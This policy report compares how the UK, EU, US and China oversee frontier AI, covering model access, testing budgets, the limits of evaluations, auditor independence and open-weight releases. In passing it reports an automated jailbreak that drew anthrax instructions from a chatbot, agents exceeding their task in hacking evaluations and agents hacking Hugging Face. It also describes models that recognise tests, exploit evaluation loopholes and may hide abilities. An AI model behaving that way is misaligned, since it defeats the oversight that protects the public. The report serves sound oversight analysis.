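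The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company and public officials disagree about whether a model is safe. Disagreement may be the most serious problem. If AISI found that a model's safeguards were easy to defeat, but the company thought they were good enough, the company could release the model anyway.

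AISI's access to new models failed in September 2026. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, which it was then offering only to a group of American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes the request as AISI's second blow that month. Two days before the request became public, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

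The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had changed its mind, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The actual gap was probably longer, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the first report.

A British law would have solved only part of this problem. Parliament could forbid companies to sell a model in Britain until AISI has tested it. Such a law would have covered the public models launched on 22 September, but not Mythos 5.1 while Anthropic offered it only to Americans. The EU's powers have the same weakness because they also depend on the company wanting to sell to Europeans. If a European demand conflicted with a request from Washington, a company might delay its European launch, and Britain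 would have less influence over that choice because its market is smaller.

### Ten gaps in Britain's arrangements

The parliamentary committee published its report on 18 November 2026. The table matches each of the ten gaps it lists with the closest function on the checklist and the nearest EU rule. The matching is original to this reference report.

| Gap in the UK | Function | Nearest EU rule |
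|---|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm or risk | Limit risk | Providers must reduce systemic risks, but signatories of the Code write their own criteria |
| No statutory power to get access to models | Verify | The AI Office can require access |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Verify | The Code requires outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Weak controls on training, containment and internal deployment | Limit risk | The Act covers risks from development, but probably not every internal model |
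| No proof of safety before release | Limit risk | The Code requires a risk report, but release does not need approval |
| No compulsory incident reports | Get information | Providers must report serious incidents |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Stop | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Limit risk | Systemic-risk duties cover open-weight models, but a recall cannot retrieve the copies |
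| Inadequate liability and redress | Penalise | The Commission can fine providers, and victims rely on other laws |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Get information | EU whistleblower law covers reports of violations of the Act |

Four of the ten gaps concern limits on risk, and the EU has not fully closed any of them. It does better on incident reports and access to models. British ministers could therefore copy many of the EU's powers to obtain information, but they would have to look elsewhere for a clear rule on how much risk is acceptable.

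None of the gaps is about keeping rules up to date, although the committee says elsewhere that regulation must become more flexible. It suggests that Britain may need five approaches at once:

- targeted laws against known risks
- a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm
- a framework of digital rights, with remedies for people whose rights a company violates
- criminal penalties for using models to cause harm
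- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety.

The duty to prevent harm is the most promising of these for addressing reckless development. British employers already have a general duty to protect their workers as far as is reasonably practicable, and Parliament does not have to amend it for each new machine. A similar duty on AI developers could cover training and internal deployment without naming a particular test. However, a company would not know exactly what it required until a regulator issued guidance or a court decided a case, and a court ruling could come too late to prevent a catastrophe. Targeted laws would give clearer instructions but go out of date sooner.

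Digital rights could help someone affected by an unfair automated decision, and criminal penalties could punish a fraudster, but neither would make a developer contain an agent during a test.

### Will Britain legislate?

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". A consultation was supposed to follow shortly after the election. According to a PoliticsHome article urging the government to act, it had not appeared more than a year after ministers promised it.

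*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the current AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told an event at Labour's autumn conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

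John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought Narayan was overstating the legal position. A developer can lawfully train a model on material that it owns or has licensed. If it uses other material without permission, the owners may sue it, but it has probably not committed a crime. The courts have not settled the question. Getty Images sued Stability AI but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

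Even if Narayan were right about the law, his argument would not address the committee's concerns. Copyright law might keep a company from training a dangerous model in Britain, but it does not protect British hospitals from one trained in California. The committee notes that most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China.

In September, the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and what reporting requirements applied to such incidents (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The business committee's November report listed the absence of mandatory incident reporting among the ten gaps it identified. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called the law patchy and said that developers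 had too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems.

The UK government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill extends security rules to data centres, which hold model weights, so it could make theft of the weights harder. But preventing theft is different from stopping a developer from taking too many risks with its own model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee planned to compare the bill with evidence on safety testing and incident reports from former employees, four AI companies and AISI, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

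In a House of Lords debate in June, the Conservative peer Lord Harper opposed a single AI regulator (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He wanted existing regulators to adopt common principles and balance them against their duties to support growth and innovation. This approach is reasonable for AI in hospitals or banks, whose regulators understand the work, but much less convincing for training runs, because no existing regulator has the job of deciding whether a frontier model is safe to build.

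A modest alternative would be to enforce what companies have already promised. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, wants to turn the Seoul commitments into legal requirements, including compulsory testing before deployment. Most frontier companies have agreed to these principles, so it would be hard for them to call the principles unreasonable. But the proposal would cover only the risks that companies recognise, unless the government also set the thresholds.

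Prime Minister Andy Burnham has put more emphasis on a global code, which he wants to develop after Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

### Compulsion or candour?

The best argument for the EU's model is that companies are least willing to share information when governments most need it. A developer with nothing to hide may well welcome AISI's testers, but one that has seen an alarming result just before a valuable release has a reason to keep them away. British officials could not force it to let them in, whereas in the EU refusing would itself be a violation.

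Britain's record supports this argument. Companies were slow to give the access they had promised at Bletchley, and in 2026 a single request from a foreign government interrupted that access. There is less evidence that legal compulsion works better. The EU's main powers are only four months old, and companies can comply with a legal demand by sending thousands of pages that don't help anyone understand the model.

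AISI's defenders can reply that companies will be more candid with testers who cannot punish them. A worrying test result given to a regulator may become evidence in a case, so a company's lawyers will want to check every sentence first. The same result given to AISI may lead to a few days of joint work and a better safeguard. American aviation applies this idea by letting pilots report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly.

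AISI's access to unreleased models and the weaknesses it has found in them are consistent with this account but do not prove it, because nobody knows what the same companies would have shown a British regulator with the power to fine them. Some companies may also have cooperated partly to make legislation seem unnecessary. If so, voluntary access has depended on the possibility of a law, and these companies could share less if ministers rule out legislation.

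Britain could gain the power to compel companies while keeping much of their candour. Parliament could give AISI a legal right to test models but leave fines and bans to a separate regulator. AISI would keep ordinary findings confidential and pass on to the regulator only those that showed a severe and uncorrected danger. Companies would be somewhat more guarded than they are now, but AISI would be of little use in an emergency if it could never report a danger. The EU could do something similar by letting technical staff hold early discussions with companies separately from the officials who prepare penalties.

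The ratings below cover powers in force in early December 2026 and leave out bills and promises.

| Function | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Limit risk | Partial: providers must reduce systemic risks, but largely decide for themselves what is acceptable | Absent: no law limits the risks that frontier developers may take |
| Get information | Partial: providers must report frontier training and serious incidents, but some internal models may escape | Partial: AISI learns a good deal, but only what developers agree to share |
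| Verify | Partial: the AI Office can require access, but its rights before release are uncertain | Partial: AISI tests models before release if developers consent |
| Stop | Partial: the Commission can withdraw a model from the market, but has no clear power to halt training or internal deployment | Absent |
| Penalise | Partial: fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, which may be too little to deter a fast-growing company | Absent: no penalty is aimed at reckless frontier development |
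| Update the rules | Partial: the Commission can change the threshold and approve a new Code without a new law, but not within months as a matter of routine | Absent: AISI can change its tests quickly, but a binding rule would need a new law |

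## Checking the staff, money and tests of the public bodies

Since August, the AI Office has been able to make a company hand over documents about a frontier model and, if necessary, give access to the model itself. Whether a public body can understand what it receives depends on its money and skilled staff, the time it gets with a model, how much its tests reveal, and its freedom to report an unwelcome result.

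### Money and people

AISI is the strongest of the three main bodies. DSIT (2026), AISI's parent department in the British government, reported that the institute had grown to over 100 technical staff, tested more than 30 advanced models and secured access agreements with the major developers. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports £360 million (about $480 million) in government backing but doesn't give the period it covers.

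Comparisons with CAISI suggest that AISI, its British counterpart, gets $80–90 million a year. ABC News reported in November that CAISI's budget was $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, also counts a government loan, which brings CAISI's total to $15 million. According to the article, AISI has almost six times as much money as CAISI and more than three times as many staff.

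The AI Office is bigger, but most of its staff work outside its AI safety unit. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, the European Commission told the European Parliament that the Office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in the unit. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted slightly fewer people in the unit. If ten companies had models with systemic risk, either figure would mean about four officials per company, who also have to handle incidents and write guidance.

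Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That would be about four times as many as the present unit has. If AI's time horizon doubles every 4.2 months, it grows fourfold in less than nine months, so a hiring plan that ends in 2030 is slow.

Pay is only part of the difficulty in hiring. Apart from senior leaders, AISI's staff can earn up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000), and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. When the AI Office had about 125 staff, it had still not hired a head for its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. It had attracted good people from Google and AISI, but governments as a whole gain no expertise when one public body recruits from another.

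Outsiders know least about computing power. AISI tells job applicants that it has "substantial funding and computing resources" but gives no amount.

### What CAISI would cost

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. IFP divided the tasks into four groups, estimated the staff needed for each, and compared the results with staffing at similar organisations, including AISI.

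| Work | Cost per year | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bring AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | Hiring leading researchers, working with the defence research agency DARPA |
| Develop tests and standards | $24.6 million | Tests for help with biological weapons, hidden backdoors and resistance to attack |
| Monitor AI and run the tests | $13.7 million | Regular tests of American and foreign models |
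| Share findings and coordinate | $10.2 million | International standards, incident response, work with industry |
| Everything else | About $32 million | Support staff, overheads, outside contracts, computing power |

IFP prices an employee at about $350,000 a year. This is a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and other costs. At that price, the first four rows would pay for about 150 people. IFP then adds 10% for other overheads, and on top of that subtotal another 10% for contracts and 8% for computing power. The computing budget therefore works out at

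$84 million / 1.18 × 0.08 ≈ $5.7 million.

A limited version of CAISI would cost $26 million and could run basic tests for the most serious risks, but it would have little capacity to work with industry or other countries. The White House has asked Congress for about that much, $27 million, for the 2027 fiscal year. It prepared the request before the release of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

$84 million is probably too little to prevent reckless AI development, because it covers testing and advice but not inspecting companies or enforcing rules. Recent experience also suggests that CAISI would have to keep most of its test builders building tests. The best models have already outgrown AISI's longest hacking tasks and, within eight months, most of ARC-AGI-3. IFP assumes instead that CAISI's tests could run for many years before needing major updates, so the staff who build them could move on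 to other work.

IFP's cost estimate could also be too high. It applies one salary to everyone, which overstates the cost of administrators, and other agencies could share the work on weapons tests. IFP consulted people at evaluation organisations, who may be inclined to think evaluation deserves more money.

Companies rarely disclose what they spend on testing alone, so the closest comparison is with their total research spending. At the rate OpenAI was spending on research and development in early 2025, CAISI's $15 million would have lasted about ten hours, and $84 million a little over two days. IFP also calculates that the US would need to spend $850 million a year to devote the same share of its government budget to this work as the UK does.

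Hardly anyone in Washington argues that CAISI has enough resources. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in January that it "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). Representative Obernolte thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Yet his own bill to put CAISI into law provides only $20 million, because a House rule stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling that the appropriations committee sets.

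### What the testers have found

AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The Star describes a test in which four AISI experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, until it gave them a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. In another test, AISI needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

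AISI passes such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities that AISI found. According to Transformer, they list none that CAISI found.

These lists are good evidence that AISI's work reaches the people who can repair a model. They are weaker evidence of how safe the models were afterwards, because a repair may block one method of attack and leave similar ones open. CAISI's absence from the lists doesn't prove that it found nothing, since a company can fix a flaw without crediting the finder. CAISI is small, but Transformer reports that many people consider its technical staff among the best in Washington. It has published research on serious security weaknesses in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and American businesses could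 use this research when choosing a model.

The AI Office has a shorter record. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. That speed shows that the staff were ready to use their simplest power. Reviewing the replies will test whether a unit of about 40 people can find what matters.

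### How much can testers do in a month?

The American executive order lets the government have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to trusted partners. AISI has no legal right to any period of access. It published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, though it may have had access for longer.

Thirty days is plenty for some tests. Skilled people can quickly find a hole in a model's safeguards, as AISI did in six hours with the OpenAI chatbot. Testers can also run existing hacking tasks on many computers at once, so long tasks need not take many days.

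Reading the results is slower. IFP points out that evaluators have to go through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check whether it solved a problem properly, guessed, or failed because the question was faulty. As an invented example, suppose a test has 50 tasks and the model attempts each six times, producing 300 records. If each record takes two hours to review, one person would need 600 hours, or 15 weeks. Four people could finish in a month, and 15 could finish in a week. Another AI model could read most of the records, but the testers would then need to know how often that model misses something.

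Other questions take more than a month to answer. To learn whether a model helps beginners make a weapon, researchers have to recruit people, give the model to only some of them, and compare how the two groups do. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up work there. And if a new model passes every task in an old test, somebody has to write a harder test before anyone can measure what the model can do.

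A testing window also has to leave time for repairs. If testers find a serious flaw on day 28 of a 30-day window, the developer has two days to fix it, and nobody has time to check whether the fix works. A better rule would start the window when testers receive the version the company intends to release, and restart part of it after any major change. The length of a delay would then depend on what the testers find. Companies would dislike this, but they could plan for it by sharing models earlier.

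Even a well-staffed testing body can be unable to run tests when a new model arrives. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents had gone beyond their task during one of its hacking evaluations, and it paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it then tightened the agents' internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. It could not resume most of its evaluations until the end of September, when the White House was asking OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from AISI.

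### What a passed test proves

As Bengio and colleagues argued, a test can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out. The chatbot in AISI's anthrax test would have passed if the experts had stopped after the first few questions.

A worked example shows how much a pass is worth. Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance that a new model has a certain dangerous ability, and that their test finds the ability 70% of the time when it is there. Suppose also that the test never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance that it has the ability anyway is

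(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7) ≈ 11%.

Passing the test reduces the chance that the model has the ability from 30% to 11%, which is still a high risk. If the test found the ability 95% of the time, a pass would reduce the chance to 2%. But nobody knows the detection rate for a new model.

A safeguard that withstands many test attacks can still fail in use. If 1,000 independent attempts to defeat it all fail, the true success rate of such attempts could still be as high as about 0.3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts). A model with millions of users might face 100,000 such attempts, and at that rate about 300 would succeed. Criminals may also think of methods that the testers did not try.

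Detection rates depend heavily on elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its best. A model's score can change greatly with the software around it, the tools it can use and the number of attempts it gets, and IFP notes that finding the best setup takes experimentation. A small team with little time and $5.7 million worth of computing power may therefore underestimate what a model could do for a well-funded user. The Star reports that AISI's researchers are not told how companies train their best models, so they have to work out a model's likely strengths from the outside.

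More worryingly, the model may behave differently because it recognises the test. AISI is studying whether models do this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. In the example above, if the model hid its ability from every test, a pass would leave the chance at 30%. More tests of the same kind would not help, because they would miss the ability for the same reason. Retraining the model to try its hardest might help, which is one reason Bengio and colleagues wanted auditors to be able to do this.

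Officials could rely less on pre-release tests if they could monitor models closely after release, but AI systems are also becoming harder to monitor, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Tests are still useful because a failure is often reason enough to demand a repair or delay a release, even though some failures will prove harmless in practice. But passing a test is a poor reason to declare a model safe. Governments should therefore use tests mainly to trigger precautions. Before relaxing any precautions, they should ask developers for other evidence, such as how the developers contain a model and what happens if a safeguard fails.

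### From a result to a decision

Even a clear test result may change nothing, because few rules require action when a model reaches a given score. When a new version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, no law required a response. Companies set their own thresholds, and those the NSA uses are secret.

The American decisions in June show what can happen without agreed thresholds. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced it offline, and CAISI's director reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little influence, and that the outcome depended mostly on which advisers and business leaders the president listened to. Nobody in the federal government or the companies has to listen to CAISI, and giving it five times the money would improve its tests but would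 not change that.

A useful threshold would name a task, a success rate and what the developer must do when a model reaches it. For example, if a model completes a certain attack in at least 1 of 10 attempts, the developer would have to show, before releasing it, that its safeguards stop outsiders from using that ability. The threshold also has to be well below the dangerous level. If the ability doubles every 4.2 months and the safeguard takes about four months to build, developers need to start work when the model is at about half the dangerous level. Tests may miss some of what the model can do, so the threshold should be lower still.

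Setting such a threshold requires a political judgement about how much risk is acceptable, which testers cannot make for a government. But without a threshold, a company can always say that a result is not quite bad enough to act on.

### Goodwill and former colleagues

AISI sees an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, so its staff have a reason not to embarrass companies. It has still said that every leading model has serious gaps. It also shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies. This is sensible when a finding would help criminals, but outsiders can't tell whether the secrecy protects the public or a company's reputation.

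A legal right to test models would remove the fear of losing access. It would also help to have a rule that AISI publishes its findings, unless they are too dangerous to release, after giving the company a fixed period to repair the flaw. Security researchers commonly do this, often allowing 90 days.

Many of the best testers used to work for the companies whose models they now test. According to AISI, its chief technology officer led OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and a research director between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, led research on aligning models at OpenAI. Former insiders know where to look for problems, and a government that refused to hire them would struggle to find anyone as good. But someone who hopes to return to a company in two years may hesitate to anger it.

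Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, dealt with one such conflict by selling a stake in Anthropic after joining the institute. The company was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and by May 2026 its value was expected to reach $900 billion, so he gave up a large potential gain. Governments could require all senior testers to sell such shares and to stay out of decisions about recent employers. Banning testers from joining an AI company for a year or two after leaving would protect further against conflicts, but it would also make recruitment harder unless the government paid them during that time.

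Ties to industry can also be an excuse for political interference. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, four days after Burns became CAISI's director. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic.

### Changes of mandate

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, stepped down after three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that Arvind Raman, who heads CAISI's parent institute, took over temporarily in July. CAISI still had no permanent leader in November.

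In May the Commerce Department removed details of CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish again where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers and had shown businesses which Chinese models to avoid.

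Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or bury findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. The events of June partly support that view, since CAISI had little effect on the decision while it was distant from the White House. However, a tester who reports informally to the president's staff would find it hard to publish results that the staff dislike.

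Governments had changed both institutes' direction before. UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) reproduces a February 2025 statement in which a British minister emphasised national security and protecting citizens from crime. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American AI Safety Institute into what the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called a "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" centre. The new focus on security is defensible, because hacking and biological weapons are among the most serious risks. But neither change needed a legislative vote, and another minister could just as easily move the staff to less useful work.

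Both institutes also belong to departments that promote economic growth. DSIT is backing British AI companies through a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million, far more than it gives AISI in a year. Ministers under pressure to show growth may not welcome a finding that delays a popular product.

The usual remedy is to establish the body in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced Obernolte's bill to do this for CAISI in June. The idea has support on the right as well as among safety advocates. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* calls for Congress to authorise CAISI, increase its funding and protect its mission "against political turnover". The bill would order a study of whether to move CAISI out of its parent institute. Some lawmakers have considered moving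 it to the Department of Energy, which has supercomputers and experience with nuclear secrets.

A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish, but a president could still leave the top job empty or appoint someone compliant. Congress could address this more directly by requiring CAISI to publish a summary of each assessment within a set time and to tell Congress whenever it withholds one.

### Who pays the auditor?

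The White House accord relies on auditors whom the companies choose and pay. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to describe a serious weakness as a minor one. The draft Great American AI Act would have required companies to hire an auditor licensed by CAISI, but would have let them ignore its recommendations.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres for the government's own tests. It models the plan on the programme the US government uses to approve cloud services, so federal agencies would keep the final decision. The federation acknowledges that adding an assessor would take extra time. The centres depend on the Defense Department, which wants to use frontier AI itself, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

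A levy on AI developers could stop auditors' pay from depending on what they find. Each developer would pay into a common fund according to its size, and a public body would choose the auditor and set the fee. A company could then no longer dismiss an auditor for reporting problems, although auditors might still hope for other work from it. The public body would need enough skilled staff to recognise a poor audit, which in the United States would mean a much larger CAISI.

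## Checking reach across borders: China, open-weight models and international agreements

Even a much larger CAISI would have no authority over a developer in Beijing. A government that wants foreign developers to be careful can shut careless ones out of its market, cut off their supply of chips, or persuade the developers' own governments to act. The EU's AI Act relies on access to the European market, so a Chinese company that does no business in Europe has no obligations to the AI Office. Oversight of that company then depends largely on what China requires.

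### What China and South Korea require

China's main rule for chatbots, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect in August 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Hundreds of services have registered. The regulator can suspend services that break the rules and have foreign ones blocked.

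A national standard in force since November 2025 lists 31 risks that companies should check for, in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses. A company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers it samples must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer.

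California's and the EU's rules contain no pass marks like these. But the Chinese ones suit censorship better than catastrophic risk. A model that refuses 95% of forbidden questions answers one in 20. If each attempt were independent, someone who rephrased a request for a weapon recipe 20 times would get an answer with probability

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The Measures also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The exemption covers training and internal deployment, when an agent might first escape its developer's control. It also seems to cover services sold only abroad.

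Chinese authorities recognise the larger dangers. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, discusses loss of control over AI and the help AI could give with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but the framework is only guidance. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring of AI risks and gives officials a basis for stricter rules later. None of these documents requires a developer to show that a model is safe before using it internally, or to halt a dangerous training run.

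The Chinese government may be able to stop a company without a written rule, because officials have great informal influence over business and a developer would probably obey a private instruction to halt. But foreign governments can't tell when officials use that influence, or whether the aim is to prevent accidents or to speed up development. American officials will find little evidence in China's published rules that Chinese developers are careful.

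South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, addresses the risks at issue more directly. Developers of the most advanced models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and prepare for safety incidents. The Act covers foreign companies whose AI affects people in South Korea, and the larger ones must appoint a local representative. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000. A developer that gained $500 million by skipping tests would gain 25,000 times that amount. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

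### What open-weight release does to national powers

A closed model stays on its developer's servers, but an open-weight model is released as files that others can download. Within hours of release, people in many countries may have copies, and these remain even if the developer deletes the original. Anyone with moderate skill can also retrain a copy so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. For this reason, British MPs listed weak safeguards for irreversible release among their ten gaps. The table shows how release affects the powers on the checklist.

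| Power | After an open-weight release |
|---|---|
| Limit risk | Users can remove the safeguards, so a limit has to apply before release |
| Get information | The developer cannot see most uses of the model, so it has few incidents to report |
| Verify | Anyone can test the model without the developer's consent |
| Stop | Officials can order websites and cloud companies to remove the model, but cannot retrieve private copies |
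| Penalise | Officials can fine a developer that has staff or money in the country, but have little hold over others |
| Update the rules | New requirements apply to the next model, while old copies stay as they are |

Open weights make verification easier. CAISI could study DeepSeek's models without asking DeepSeek. Officials also keep some influence over use, because the largest open models need servers with several expensive chips, which most people would have to rent. Cloud companies could refuse to run a model that a government considered dangerous. That would stop casual misuse, but not a criminal group with its own servers or a cloud company in a country that doesn't require this.

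Open weights have benefits that many governments won't give up easily. A hospital, for example, can run an open model without sending patients' records to an outside company. China treats openness as a principle. At a G20 ministers' meeting in September, its vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, described open source as part of AI's genes and a way to narrow the digital divide, according to Yicai's news report *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). Any agreement to restrict open releases would have to overcome that position.

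### How much time a restriction buys

If an open model can soon do what a restricted closed model does, the restriction buys only a delay. Recent estimates of the lag between open and closed models vary:

- AISI puts it at four to seven months for hacking.
- Epoch AI's estimate for hacking, from October 2026, is six to seven months.
- The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), puts it at about three months.

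Raschka's estimate differs mainly because it used general benchmark scores and compared the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with closed models that the public could use. Developers can train for popular benchmarks, which may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are in difficult work such as hacking. Counting models that companies offer only to selected partners would probably lengthen Raschka's estimate of the lag. The estimate also depends on its date, because the gap shrinks suddenly when a strong open model comes out and then grows until the next one.

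The lag limits what a national restriction can achieve. Suppose a government blocks a closed model for R months from the day the company would have released it, and a foreign developer publishes an equally capable open model L months after that day. The restriction then delays access to the capability by

D = min(R, L).

A one-year ban delays access only for the length of the lag, whether that is three months or seven. A 30-day testing period has its full effect because it is shorter than either lag. If officials discover the danger only after the model has been on sale for two months, a ban then delays access by one to five months.

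The formula assumes that the restriction does not change L, but it might. Developers can train a model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation, but only if they can use the stronger model. Blocking a closed model could therefore slow the open ones as well. The lag also describes average performance, so an open model could match one dangerous ability much sooner or later than the rest.

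A lag of a few months may give software companies time to fix weaknesses that a new model finds, and give laboratories that sell synthetic DNA time to improve their screening. At AISI's doubling time of 4.2 months, the best closed model can complete hacking tasks about 1.6 times as long as the best open model can if the lag is three months, and about 3.2 times as long if it is seven months. Defenders who get the closed model early benefit from this gap only if they use the time to prepare.

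A ban on open releases in only one country would achieve even less. Raschka estimates that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, is about six months behind the best closed models. If the United States banned American open-weight models, anyone could still download the Chinese model Kimi.

### What governments have agreed

The most practical cooperation is among testing bodies. Nine countries and the EU founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, and later dropped "safety" from its name. Its members compare methods and run joint tests, which helps a small institute avoid repeating a large one's mistakes. China is not a member. The network also cannot require anyone to hand over a model, so AISI's membership gave it no right to the new American models it lost access to in September.

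The United States and China have made less progress. Their officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, but according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the delegations were mismatched, with Washington sending technical experts and Beijing sending political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the US administration changed, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

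In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments set up the dialogue and promised a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, according to *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the White House used almost the same words, but wrote "super intelligence" where China wrote "AI". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The published understanding does not oblige either country to limit, test or stop anything.

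A working incident channel could still prevent a serious mistake. If an agent escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese power grid, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government. In a quick call, American officials could explain what had happened and help Chinese engineers stop the agent. But two months after the understanding, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Without an agreed threshold, each government can decide that an embarrassing incident isn't serious enough to report. American officials also can't report an incident if the company involved hasn't told them about it.

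In November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the dialogue would also cover methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This might be the most useful part for preventing reckless development, because better tests can make a developer more careful without a treaty. Sharing these tests carries some risk, since a test for dangerous hacking can also show a rival how to improve at hacking. The two sides could start by sharing ways to contain AI agents, which would help careful developers a lot without helping attackers much.

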